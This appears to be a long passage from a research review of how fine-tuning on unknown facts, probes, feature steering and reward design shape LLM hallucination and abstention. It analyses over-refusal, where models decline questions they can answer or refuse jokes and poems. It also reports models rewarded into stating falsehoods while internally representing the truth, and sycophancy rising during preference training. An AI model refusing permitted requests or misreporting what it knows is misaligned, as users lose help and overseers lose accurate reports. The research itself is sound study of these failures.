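In *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning*, Liu, Jaakkola and colleagues (2024) instead kept unfamiliar facts in the targets and changed what the model knew when it learned to write them.

Their method has two stages. The model first learns the facts from plain statements, each repeated in several paraphrases, and stores them in a LoRA adapter, a small set of added parameters. The researchers freeze this knowledge adapter and train a separate skill adapter on the task itself, such as writing biographies. By then the model knows everything in the target answers and can produce them by recalling it. Before testing, the researchers remove the knowledge adapter:

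$$\text{training: } \theta_0 + \Delta_{\text{know}} + \Delta_{\text{skill}} \qquad\qquad \text{use: } \theta_0 + \Delta_{\text{skill}}$$

Here $\theta_0$ means the original parameters of Llama-3-8B. The training biographies and medical summaries were about invented subjects, which the model could not have known from pretraining. For short questions, the researchers mixed invented and real facts. The table shows the percentage of claims or answers about real subjects that were correct.

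| Training | Biographies | Medical summaries | Short questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT on real data | 32.7 | 69.9 | 46.4 |
| With invented data, facts not taught first | 15.4 | 64.4 | 45.0 |
| With invented data, facts taught first | 45.3 | 74.4 | 47.9 |

The same invented biographies that badly damaged one model improved another, so the target texts can't be harmful in themselves. The harm depends on whether the model has the facts when it learns to write the biographies. Comparing models trained on the same texts tests this more directly than deleting or rewriting claims, which also changes the length and content of what the model imitates.

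But the 30-point gap for biographies probably overstates the effect. Each invented person had several knowledge adapters with different facts, and the target biography included only the facts from the adapter in use. Without the adapters, the model saw the same request with different answers and could not tell which to give. It was also trained with settings chosen to match prerequisite learning, which may not have suited it. For short questions, Liu and colleagues used a simpler version with one set of facts, and the gap was about three points.

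In a further test, the researchers created two knowledge adapters with conflicting facts about new invented people. For example, Mira Telka is an astrophysicist in one and an architect in the other. With either adapter, the model gave the matching answer about 95% of the time, although the skill adapter had not been trained on these people. The skill adapter had evidently learned to use whatever facts the network stored. The researchers did not put the same knowledge adapters into an ordinarily fine-tuned model, so the test doesn't show that ordinary SFT teaches anything different.

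This favours the behavioural account over interference less than it seems to, because prerequisite learning removes the incentive to guess but also keeps new facts out of the parameters that the model uses later, where they might damage old ones. When Liu and colleagues asked about the invented people from training, the model with only the skill adapter answered 4% of the questions correctly, about the same as a model that had never seen them. After SFT without the first stage, the model answered 58% correctly. Testing the model with the knowledge adapter still in place would help separate the two explanations. Interference predicts that some of the damage would return, whereas a well-learned habit of recalling facts should survive.

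### Whether abstention is another surface habit

Even if all these results hold, the models may not have learned anything about their own knowledge. If SFT can teach a model to answer without hedging because a prompt looks like a question, it might also teach a model to say "I don't know" because a question looks obscure.

Some models learn to abstain only when the prompt tells them to. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model trained on prompts, half of which included an instruction to say "I don't know" if a question was unanswerable. When the researchers left the instruction out at test time, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions dropped to zero.

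Refusal can also spread to requests that require no particular knowledge. The model trained with Recall Rewrite declined 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, mostly requests for jokes, poems and riddles. Its training data contained refusals of such requests, including "Tell me a funny joke!", because the rewriting model had refused too readily. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found that teaching a model to refuse harmful requests and then to decline questions it couldn't answer substantially reduced its correct answers, while teaching them in the reverse order did not.

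Over-refusal is common even in tests restricted to factual questions. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Express Knowledge Boundary from Their Own Signals*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama2-Chat-7B on TriviaQA, once with only correct answers and once with an expression of ignorance replacing the answers the model didn't know. They tested both versions on new TriviaQA questions and on two other datasets, Natural Questions and PopQA. Questions count as known if the original model answered them correctly.

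| Test questions | Known, answered correctly: correct targets | Known, answered correctly: abstention targets | Not known, declined or answered correctly: correct targets | Not known, declined or answered correctly: abstention targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 93.9% | 80.8% | 6.2% | 78.0% |
| Natural Questions | 88.6% | 45.5% | 3.1% | 87.6% |
| PopQA | 93.5% | 62.8% | 1.9% | 83.6% |

With abstention targets, the model lost more than half of its known answers on Natural Questions. Chen and colleagues also tried a rule that involved no training to abstain and withheld any answer containing a token whose probability fell below a threshold set on TriviaQA. On Natural Questions, this rule kept only 33.4% of the known answers. Since a rule based directly on the model's probabilities also withheld many known answers, over-refusal on a new dataset may mean that the threshold is in the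 wrong place, not that the refusals are unrelated to the model's uncertainty.

Flaws in the training data can also cause over-refusal. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) identifies two. The model may represent two questions almost identically even though it is trained to answer one and say "I don't know" to the other, so it also refuses the question it could have answered. A model can also learn some answers during fine-tuning while the data still train it to decline those questions. Better recall doesn't seem to solve the problem. When Liu and colleagues extended prerequisite learning to include abstention, the model still declined 33.6% of the questions it knew, compared with 35.5% for a method in the style of *R-Tuning*.

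Other results are hard to explain as a reaction to the form of the question. All 500 biography requests used the same wording and differed only in the name. Recall Rewrite led the model to decline 252 of them. The model trained on the original answers wrote biographies of 248 of those 252 people, and in 224 of these biographies, fewer than 40% of the claims were true. It described Maja Jager, a Danish archer, as a Swedish singer who had won a television talent show. Only one of the 248 biographies was mostly correct, that of the Brazilian politician Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva.

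Liu and colleagues also used only invented people to teach a model three kinds of response. They varied how many paraphrases of each fact the model learned from, and chose the target response by how well it should have known the fact: a plain answer, "I think it might be" or "I don't know". When they asked about real people and things, the model generally gave more confident responses about subjects whose Wikipedia pages had more views. It can't have memorised which real subjects to be unsure about, because the training data for this skill contained no real subjects.

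So models can learn to abstain based on something closely related to knowledge, although they do so imprecisely. But fame is also related to knowledge, and a rare name is easy to recognise. A model that declines to write about Maja Jager may be responding to its lack of facts about her or only to how rarely it has seen her name, and its refusal looks the same in both cases.

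## Whether the fine-tuned model still registers that it does not know

A model can misreport its knowledge only if it still has some record of what it knows. Suppose a fine-tuned model answers "Louisiana" to the Benedict question without hedging. That answer misreports what the model knows if its activations still differ between questions it can answer and questions it can't, but not if training has erased that difference.

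Forgotten facts raise a related question, which is whether the network still stores the right answer when it gives a wrong one.

### How a probe works

Researchers usually look for such a record with a probe. They collect questions that the model can and can't answer, run the model on each, and save the activations of one layer at one position, often the last token of the question. These activations form a vector $h$ of a few thousand numbers. The probe turns it into a score:

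$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ so that the score is high for known questions and low for unknown ones, while the language model stays unchanged. The researchers then test the probe on new questions.

The usual test score is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen known question scores higher than a randomly chosen unknown one. For example, suppose a probe gives three known questions 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two unknown questions 0.5 and 0.2. The known question scores higher in five of the six known-unknown pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores would give about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

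The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If fine-tuning halved all five, the AUROC would still be 0.83, but a rule that declines every question scoring below 0.3 would decline three questions instead of one. A probe's AUROC can therefore stay the same after fine-tuning even if the signal has shifted enough to change what the model does.

### Probes before and after fine-tuning

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* that fine-tuning damages a model's ability to say that it doesn't know something but leaves its awareness of not knowing intact. They started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an assistant model that already declines some questions, and fine-tuned it on HotpotQA, a set of questions that usually require facts from two documents. Afterwards, the model was much worse at declining questions it should decline.

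They then trained a probe on each layer of the fine-tuned model to separate answerable from unanswerable questions in FalseQA, one of the three parts of UnknownBench, and they describe the AUROC as high in every layer. The AUROC also stayed high when they trained probes on the original model and applied them to the fine-tuned one without retraining. The second result is more informative, because a probe trained on the fine-tuned model might have found a different signal from the one in the original model. The original probes could also have failed, since representations can drift during fine-tuning, as Kaplan and colleagues observed.

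However, the unanswerable questions in FalseQA rest on false premises. An invented example is "In which year did the Moon move to Minnesota?" A probe could recognise such a question from its odd combination of words, without any information about which answers the model has learned. The Benedict question is an ordinary one with an answer that the model lacks. The probe results therefore show that information about whether a question makes sense survives fine-tuning, but they leave open whether the model also retains information about which answers it lacks.

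### How quickly refusals return

As further evidence, Shi and colleagues retrained the fine-tuned model on a dataset that included "I don't know" answers, built following *R-Tuning*. The model's honesty scores rose sharply after only 60 gradient updates. They take this speed as a sign that the model had remained aware of what it did not know.

The table shows the average performance of the model fine-tuned on HotpotQA across five tests of unanswerable questions. Some of the averages were calculated from the paper's separate results. F1 combines the share of unanswerable questions that the model refuses with the share of its refusals that are for unanswerable questions. The refusal gap is the refusal rate on unanswerable questions minus the rate on answerable ones.

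| Treatment | F1 (%) | Refusal gap (points) | HotpotQA accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 52.0 | 31.1 | 30.7 |
| "I don't know" examples mixed into fine-tuning | 63.7 | 5.7 | 29.2 |
| Retraining on "I don't know" examples afterwards | 70.6 | 33.4 | 27.1 |
| Neuron repair | 72.8 | 42.6 | 30.3 |

Retraining raised F1 by almost 19 points but widened the refusal gap by only about two, so most of the recovery must have come from refusing more questions of both kinds, answerable and unanswerable. This can raise F1 because a model that declines every question gets an F1 of 67% when half of them are unanswerable. The model in the second row scored almost exactly that on FalseQA, where it declined unanswerable questions only 2.3 percentage points more often than answerable ones.

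The speed of the recovery is weak evidence that the fine-tuned model still registers what it does not know, because a model can learn to refuse more often without registering this. The first row seems to be stronger evidence, since after fine-tuning and before any repair, the model still declined unanswerable questions 31 points more often than answerable ones. It declined fewer questions than it should have, but it was still using some signal that separates the two kinds. This fits the idea that fine-tuning makes a model less likely to refuse overall, without much changing which questions it is most likely to refuse.

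### Resetting neurons

The neuron repair involves no further training. Shi and colleagues estimate how much each neuron matters for declining questions, $s_{\text{hon}}$, and for the task the model was fine-tuned on, $s_{\text{task}}$, from the squared gradients of the corresponding losses. They rank the neurons in each layer by

$$r = s_{\text{hon}} \times \log \frac{s_{\text{hon}}}{s_{\text{task}}}$$

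The method favours neurons that matter for declining to answer but less for the task. In the layers where fine-tuning changed these neurons most, the method resets them to their values before fine-tuning. Because the restored neurons no longer fit the fine-tuned ones around them, it then applies a correction that brings the activations on honesty examples closer to those of the original model.

The procedure used 256 examples, half for honesty and half for the task, and changed 20% of the parameters. It took about four minutes on one GPU, compared with nearly nine for retraining on 5,000 examples. It widened the refusal gap by 11.5 points with almost no loss of accuracy. Shi and colleagues report similar improvements on Llama 3, Qwen and Mistral models, and also tried fine-tuning on medical and biomedical questions.

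Resetting the same number of randomly chosen neurons and applying the same correction still gave a gap of 36.3 points, so the choice of neurons matters less than one might expect. The repair also reinstates parts of the original model, which could have restored a lost signal along with the means of expressing it. Its success therefore doesn't show that the signal had survived fine-tuning.

A larger limitation for the present question is that Shi and colleagues fine-tuned on existing question sets without selecting questions by whether the model could answer them. The data must have included many unknown facts, since even the fine-tuned model answered only 31% of the HotpotQA test questions correctly. But the data also included known facts, and, as in the LoRA experiment, no comparison model was trained on known facts alone, so the answer format may have been enough to reduce refusals. The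 study tested ordinary SFT, so it is only indirect evidence about SFT on unknown facts.

### Whether the network uses the signal

Even a perfect probe shows only that information is present in the network. A network might encode that a name is rare while processing it, and a probe could read that information even if it had no effect on whether the network answered or refused.

A model's token probabilities can contain information about what it knows that doesn't affect what it says about itself. Before fine-tuning Llama2-Chat-7B, Chen and colleagues asked it whether it knew the answers to TriviaQA questions. Its replies identified only 7.5% of the questions it couldn't answer. Their rule based on token probabilities identified 86.2% of them, although it also withheld 38.2% of the correct answers.

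To show that a network uses a signal, researchers must change it and observe the output. They can add the direction $w$ to the activations (steering) and see whether the model starts answering where it used to refuse. They can remove the direction from everything the network computes and see whether refusals disappear. Or they can copy activations from a known question into an unknown one (activation patching). In each case they also need to test a similar change in a random direction, since any large disturbance may alter the model's output. Removal is often more convincing than steering, because steering can push activations far outside their normal range.

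### Recognising a name

The best evidence of this kind comes from models that were not fine-tuned specifically on unknown facts. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Many of these directions, called features, correspond to something a person can recognise. An autoencoder learns its dictionary from ordinary text, without labels for what the model knows.

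The researchers asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A subject counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They looked for features that were active on one group and inactive on the other across all four types of subject. For example, one feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and another to the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The features that best separated the two groups were in the middle layers.

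These features came from the base model, but they also affected the chat model's refusals. Steering Gemma 2 2B with the unknown-subject feature made it decline nearly all of the 100 questions about each type of subject. It even declined to answer a question about a famous basketball player. Removing that feature's direction from the model's weights sharply reduced refusals. Steering with the known-subject feature had a smaller effect overall, but it led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown, a made-up player it had previously declined to discuss.

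Pretraining seems to produce a signal for familiar names, which chat training then connects to refusal. But the steering was strong, at about twice the usual length of the activation vector, and its effects were weaker in the larger models. The concern about steering strength applies less to the removal result.

Anthropic found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which declines to answer by default. A group of "can't answer" features is active at the start of any exchange with a user, and "familiar subject" features suppress them. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answers "Basketball" because his name activates the familiar-subject features. When asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, it declines to answer. When the researchers artificially activated the familiar-subject features, the model named a sport for Batkin too. This mechanism is only part of the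 explanation, because the researchers had to make large changes to the features' activity, and activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model decline to answer about Jordan.

A model can also recognise a name without knowing the requested fact about that person. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not help write. The features that indicate a known subject were weakly active, and suppressing them eventually led Claude to refuse. The false answer seems to have come from a mistaken signal that Claude could answer, so in a case like this the model isn't overriding a signal that it doesn't know.

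SFT on unknown facts could therefore produce the same fabricated answer, "Louisiana", in two ways. It could weaken the connection between unfamiliar names and refusal, so that the model still registers that Benedict is unfamiliar but answers anyway, as a misreporting policy requires. Or it could make the known-subject features respond to unfamiliar names, so that the model no longer registers that the name is unfamiliar.

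### Features after training on unknown facts

Measuring the known-subject and unknown-subject features before and after SFT on unknown facts would separate these possibilities, but no published study seems to have done this. The closest is *MoRFI* (Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas, 2026), which searched for any features that change as the share of unknown facts increases.

They repeated the main design of Gekhman's 2024 experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, using seven training sets whose share of unknown facts ranged from 0% to 100%. All three models lost accuracy in the same way. The researchers then recorded the features of the middle layer in every fine-tuned model and kept those whose activity rose or fell steadily with the share of unknown facts. To exclude chance trends, they resampled the questions 1,000 times and kept only features that ranked among the most changed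 each time. This left 160 to 713 candidates in each direction, at most 2.2% of the dictionary.

Next, they took the worst model of each kind, trained only on unknown facts for 50 epochs, and steered it with one feature at a time. Steering with the best features recovered a substantial part of the lost accuracy. A copy trained on known facts could also answer between 72% and 87% of the questions recovered this way. Suppressing features mostly worked better than amplifying them.

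This adds to the evidence that many forgotten facts are still in the network. A single direction, applied with the same strength to every question, can't contain thousands of different answers, so the answers must come from the model's parameters. The researchers conclude that unknown facts disrupt access to stored knowledge. Either interference or ungrounded answering could cause this disruption.

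The study provides less evidence on whether the model registers its ignorance. Dimakopoulos and colleagues selected features by how they changed, so the results don't show whether any of them represents a familiar name. The models also weren't trained to abstain and were scored only on whether their short answers were right. A feature that restores access to a forgotten fact may have nothing to do with declining to answer a question about Benedict.

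Ferrando and colleagues found that attention heads in the later layers, which extract facts about a subject from the position of its name, attend more to known names. Steering with the unknown-subject feature reduced this attention even when the model knew the subject. Dang and colleagues found lower attention to people's names after SFT on unknown facts. Perhaps such training makes the network process familiar names as unknown, so that it stops extracting facts it still stores. Measuring the unknown-subject feature in the models that Dang and colleagues trained would test this speculation.

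The features of Ferrando and colleagues respond to subjects, whereas users usually want to know whether a particular answer is right. For this, the researchers looked for features that predict errors when a chat model does answer. In Gemma 2B, the best one reached an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it was active on phrases about undisclosed information, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. A score of 0.73 means that the feature ranks a correct and an incorrect answer the wrong way round about a quarter of the time, so even an unmodified chat model seems to have only a rough record of when it is about to make a mistake. (A better probe might find a clearer one.)

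### Answers the model stores but does not give

So far, "unknown" has mostly meant that a model never produces the right answer. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can still hold information about that answer. They asked three chat models roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question.

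They define knowledge of a fact as the share of right-wrong answer pairs in which the right answer scores higher. The score can come from the model's output, such as the probability of generating an answer, or from a probe on its activations. They trained the probe mostly on questions that the model could answer, using one correct and one wrong answer that it had produced for each question. This taught the probe to compare answers to the same question.

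One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. The table shows how Gemma 2 9B scored six candidate answers.

| Candidate | Correct | Probability of generating it | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | About 0 | 0.028 |
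| Stellantis | No | About 0 | 0.002 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | About 0 | 0.465 |

The generation probabilities rank the right answer above the wrong one in three of the eight pairs, and the probe does so in all eight. The model never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts.

Across all questions, the probe found on average 40% more knowledge than the best score based on the model's output. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 sampled answers was right. In 9% of all questions, the model never generated the correct answer, but the probe ranked it above every wrong one. A test that relies on sampling, as SliCK does, would therefore class many facts as unknown, though for roughly one in six of those the probe could pick out the right answer from the model's activations.

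This complicates the idea of training on an unknown fact. If the model already stored "Hubbard County" but did not express it, SFT would partly teach the model to express that answer. This might do less damage than training on a completely new fact, but the experiments on unknown facts did not separate the two cases.

The probe's ranking is also weaker evidence of belief than it may appear. An earlier kind of probe, which judges single statements as true or false, may detect only uncertainty, and a model can recognise a wrong answer without knowing the right one. Ranking many answers to the same question largely avoids this problem. But the highest probe score in the Volvo table is only 0.465. Read as a probability, this means that even "Volvo Buses" is more likely wrong than right, so the activations favour the right company but don't show a confident belief in it.

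Gekhman and colleagues also used the probe to choose among the 1,000 sampled answers, which raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. When they added the correct answer by hand wherever the model had not produced it, accuracy rose to 32.0%. Many of the correct answers the probe can recognise therefore don't help in practice, because the model doesn't generate them.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) separated storage from recall without access to a model's activations, so the researchers could also study commercial models. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply the answer when given the original passage up to that point. They counted it as known only if the model also correctly answered four questions about it without the passage. Two of these questions reversed the relation. For example,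 if one question asked where Oasis played their first gig, its reverse would ask which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro stored 95% to 98% of the facts by this test, but the strongest models could not directly recall 26% to 34% of all the facts. Part of this difference comes from the definitions, because a model counts as storing a fact if it passes only one test but must pass all four to count as knowing it. Comparing popular and obscure facts is more informative, since the same tests apply to both. Gemini-3-Pro stored 99.5% of the most popular facts and 94.5% of the least popular. Among the facts it stored, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and only 63.3% of the obscure ones.

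Letting the models reason before answering helped considerably. Those designed to reason at length recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they stored but had not recalled directly, and far fewer of the facts they did not seem to store. The models also gave correct answers more consistently, so the gain can't come only from trying a wider variety of guesses.

Calderon and colleagues mention new knowledge in later training as one possible reason why a model fails to use what it learned in pretraining, but they did not test this by comparing models before and after SFT. The experiments with the largest losses required an immediate short answer, so Calderon and colleagues' method could provide a fuller check on whether the facts were forgotten. Researchers could have a fine-tuned model continue an encyclopedia passage about Milan, or reason before it answers, and see whether it produces "Italy" again.

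## Whether later training removes the effect

Most of these experiments tested models straight after SFT, but developers usually train an assistant in two more stages before release. In preference training, the model learns to favour the better of two responses to a prompt. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own responses, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to write responses like the high-scoring ones. If a fine-tuned model still has internal information about which questions it can't answer, these stages could teach it to use that information.

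### Scoring the model's own answers

The SFT target for the Benedict question is "Hubbard County" whether or not the model knows where Benedict is. But a score on the model's own answer depends on what the model knows, because a model that lacks the fact will usually answer incorrectly.

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave a model 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. As in Kang and colleagues' experiment with rewards, answering then scores higher on average than abstaining only if the answer is likely enough to be right, which here means more than 50% likely. Wei and colleagues compared this scheme with a two-way reward that gave −1 for abstentions as well as wrong answers.

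Their training method, GRPO, samples a group of responses to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose a model gives six wrong answers and two abstentions for Benedict. The average is −0.75, so the abstentions score above it and become more likely. If the model gives seven right answers and one abstention for Paris, the average is 0.875, so the abstention scores below it and becomes less likely. The same reward has these opposite effects without any label for which fact the model knew.

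With the two-way reward, all eight responses about Benedict score −1, so the model learns nothing from them. The abstention about Paris still scores below average. Training therefore discourages abstention on questions the model sometimes answers correctly, and never encourages it.

A reward can have this effect only if it distinguishes these cases. According to The Decoder, Schulman said in his 2023 talk that OpenAI's reward model predicted which of two answers was better but gave no useful signal of how much better. Such a model can't easily penalize a confident error far more than a hedged one. He added that it learned from human approval, meaning "what's convincing, what sounds right", and that raters sometimes lacked the information to check the answers.

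### What the three-way reward changed

Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on some questions from CRAG, a factual question-answering benchmark, and tested it on others. The table shows the model's results without retrieved documents, as percentages of all test questions. The last column is the percentage of questions that the model answered neither correctly nor incorrectly.

| Further training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
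|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1 | 44.5 | 15.4 |
| SFT on correct answers | 28.9 | 71.1 | 0 |
| SFT with "I don't know" for unknown facts | 25.8 | 39.5 | 34.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, two-way reward | 42.8 | 57.2 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning, three-way reward | 38.7 | 16.3 | 45.0 |

The three-way reward cut wrong answers by 28 points and right answers by only 1.4, so the model must have declined mostly questions it would have got wrong. It also declined more often than the model trained by SFT to say "I don't know", yet its rate of right answers was 13 points higher. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same reward cut wrong answers from 48.1% to 8.7% and right answers from 30.6% to 24.9%.

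As expected, Llama declined more questions when the reward for abstaining was higher. With retrieved documents, it declined 15.4% of questions when it lost half a point for abstaining, 24.0% when it scored 0 and 33.7% when it gained half a point. In theory, answering is worthwhile under these rewards when the chance of being right is above 25%, 50% and 75%, respectively.

The researchers also tested the trained models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Before further training, Llama solved 83.0% of them. With the three-way reward it solved 84.6% and declined 2.7%, whereas the model trained by SFT to abstain declined 91.3%. Ordinary SFT on correct answers cut accuracy to 16.3%, probably because short targets taught the model to skip the working. The model trained to abstain may have learned to refuse regardless of what it could solve, or it may have lost the same ability, in which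 case many of its refusals were appropriate.

A model that abstains also withholds any partial knowledge it has. RLCR, an alternative that MIT News described in April 2026, trains a model to give a confidence score with each answer. It reduced calibration error, the mismatch between stated confidence and actual accuracy, by up to 90% without lowering accuracy.

### When a model has almost stopped abstaining

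Reinforcement learning can only reinforce responses that the model produces. Llama already declined about 15% of questions before Wei and colleagues began training it, so their experiment doesn't show whether the method would work on a model that almost never declines after SFT on unknown facts.

A formula from Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, suggests that it would work slowly. For a choice between two kinds of response, they show that the expected push from one question in GRPO is

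$$(n-1)\,h(1-h)\,(\mu_1 - \mu_2)$$

Here $n$ is the number of responses in the group, $h$ is the probability of the first kind, and $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the average rewards of the two kinds. If a model abstains half the time, $h(1-h)$ is 0.25. If it abstains once in a thousand responses, $h(1-h)$ is about 0.001, so the push is about 250 times weaker, and fewer than 1% of groups of eight would contain an abstention. A developer would probably need to reintroduce some "I don't know" answers by SFT before reinforcement learning. This fits Schulman's view that a model can learn to express doubt by imitation and can learn when to do so by reinforcement learning.

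Paying too much for abstention causes the opposite problem. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a small Qwen model on grade-school maths with a reward of $r$ for a right answer, $b$ for "I don't know" and nothing for a wrong answer. When the model answered, it was right 70% of the time at the start. They predicted that it would keep answering as long as

$$\frac{0.70\,r}{b} > 1$$

No run above this threshold collapsed. With a high enough relative reward for abstaining, every run ended with the model answering at most a fifth of the problems, though it could presumably have solved many of those it declined. A reward that depends on what the model knows can therefore still teach it to respond to nearly all questions the same way, because an update on one question also changes its responses to others.

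Such a collapse is not inevitable. Adding a constant to every reward makes no difference in GRPO, so the threshold can also be calculated for Wei and colleagues' most generous reward for abstention. Llama was well below that threshold, with a ratio of about 0.7, but declined only a third of the questions. Wei and colleagues also penalised drift from the starting model, which may have helped prevent a collapse, and Llama may have been better at identifying which factual questions it could answer.

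### Rewards that teach guessing

Much reinforcement learning rewards only correct answers. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models this way on about 40,000 competition maths problems. They then tested the models on questions that had no answer, for instance because a necessary number was missing. All four models refused less often after training. On one set of maths problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% before training and 8% afterwards, although every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer.

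The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded the models for refusing them. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct now refused 85% of the unanswerable maths problems, and its accuracy on GSM8K was 85% instead of 90%. Two of the other models improved about as much. The smallest, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, refused only 4% and needed a larger share of unanswerable problems.

The new refusals spread to factual questions such as "where are all aliens located?", and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 99% of these. The researchers conclude that the models learned to recognise the limits of their own knowledge. But the model may also have started refusing ordinary factual questions, which the tests would have missed because all their answerable questions were about maths. The reward also doesn't directly teach a model to decline a question like the one about Benedict, because a refusal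 and a wrong answer both score 0 on an answerable problem, so even a wild guess has a better expected score than a refusal.

Reinforcement learning can also make a model state falsehoods while it still represents the truth. Bottman and Oblomkov gave models logic puzzles that asked whether a conclusion followed from some facts and rules. They deliberately rewarded the models for claiming that it did, even without a valid proof. When that reward was too high relative to the reward for a justified "no", the models nearly always claimed that the conclusion followed. In one of these settings, a probe fitted before the training could still recover the correct verdict from the activations afterwards. The puzzles contain all the necessary information, so a failure to recall facts doesn't explain the false claims.

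### OLMo 3 after each stage

The best evidence on a complete training sequence comes from OLMo 3, an open model family whose developers published checkpoints after each stage. Becker and colleagues asked three checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model for the same 500 biographies as in their other tests. The numbers of unsupported claims and the last column are calculated from their figures.

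| Checkpoint | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Share supported | Supported claims per biography written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 9 | 4,638 | 10,500 | 30.7% | 9.4 |
| After preference training | 200 | 5,230 | 6,200 | 45.7% | 17.4 |
| After reinforcement learning | 229 | 4,860 | 4,500 | 51.8% | 17.9 |

Refusals rose from 2% of requests to 46%, and the number of unsupported claims fell by more than half. The model still answered most requests about the study's wider range of 500 subjects. Refusals there rose only from 7 to 25 and then 29, and about 78% of the claims were supported both before and after.

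The model is unlikely to have learned enough new facts to explain a change this large. In the developers' report, *Olmo 3* (2025), the 32-billion-parameter version scored 23.7% on PopQA, a test of factual recall, after SFT, 28.5% after preference training and 25.0% after reinforcement learning. If the smaller model's recall was similarly stable, later training mainly changed what it did when it lacked the facts. Much of the fabrication after SFT would then have come from a learned tendency to answer without the facts, which was fairly easy for later training to change.

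However, refusing the harder requests can't account for the whole improvement. After preference training, the model wrote 191 fewer biographies but made about 600 more supported claims. Becker and colleagues' figures give 17.4 supported claims per biography after this training. The SFT checkpoint would have averaged only 15.5 for the same 300 people, even if all its supported claims had been about them. The later biographies must therefore have contained more true detail about at least some of these people, though almost half of their claims were still unsupported.

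Nearly all the new refusals appeared during preference training, so scoring the model on its own answers does not explain most of these gains. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), almost half of the preference pairs in that stage had a preferred answer from Qwen3-32B and a rejected answer from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, with neither written by OLMo. OLMo may have learned to decline to write about obscure people because the stronger Qwen model did so and the weaker one did not. Qwen 3 4B Instruct, a related model, declined 243 of the same 500 biographies, which is some evidence for this explanation. Copying another model's refusals could work reasonably well if both models know the same famous people, but the refusals would reflect OLMo's own knowledge only indirectly.

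The stages also differ in their training objective. For the reasoning version of OLMo 3, further SFT on the preferred answers lowered the average score on ten benchmarks from 70.3 to 64.5. Training the same model to prefer those answers to weaker ones instead raised the score to 72.9. These benchmarks don't measure abstention, but the result shows that a model can learn something different from comparing two answers than from imitating the better one.

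Preference training made the model less reliable in at least one respect. The same paper on sycophancy found that the model's rate of sycophantic agreement, or going along with what the user says, more than doubled during this stage and stayed high after reinforcement learning.

Becker and colleagues also fine-tuned the OLMo 3 base model. After ordinary SFT on OASST1, the model refused 3 times and 37.3% of its claims were supported. After SFT on the same data with the unknown claims removed by Recall Rewrite, it refused 120 times and 47.3% of its claims were supported, a slightly higher percentage than the official checkpoint reached after preference training. On the wider range of subjects, the Recall Rewrite model reached 82.7%, more than any of the official checkpoints. Changing the SFT data can therefore achieve about as much as a later training stage on these tests, at least with a small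 dataset. Nobody has shown in this setting whether doing both would combine the gains.

### Released models

The Llama model in Wei and colleagues' experiment belongs to the family that Meta aimed to make "know what it knows". As released, it abstained on the CRAG questions only about a third as often as it answered them wrongly. Training with the three-way reward reduced the wrong answers by almost two thirds, so the released model had evidently not fully used whatever distinguishes the questions it can answer.

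Qwen 3 4B Instruct did better than any of the models Becker and colleagues trained from its base version. In its biographies, 60.5% of the claims were supported, compared with 36.0% for the base model after ordinary SFT on OASST1. On the wider range of subjects, it declined 85 of 500 requests, and 85.9% of its claims were supported.

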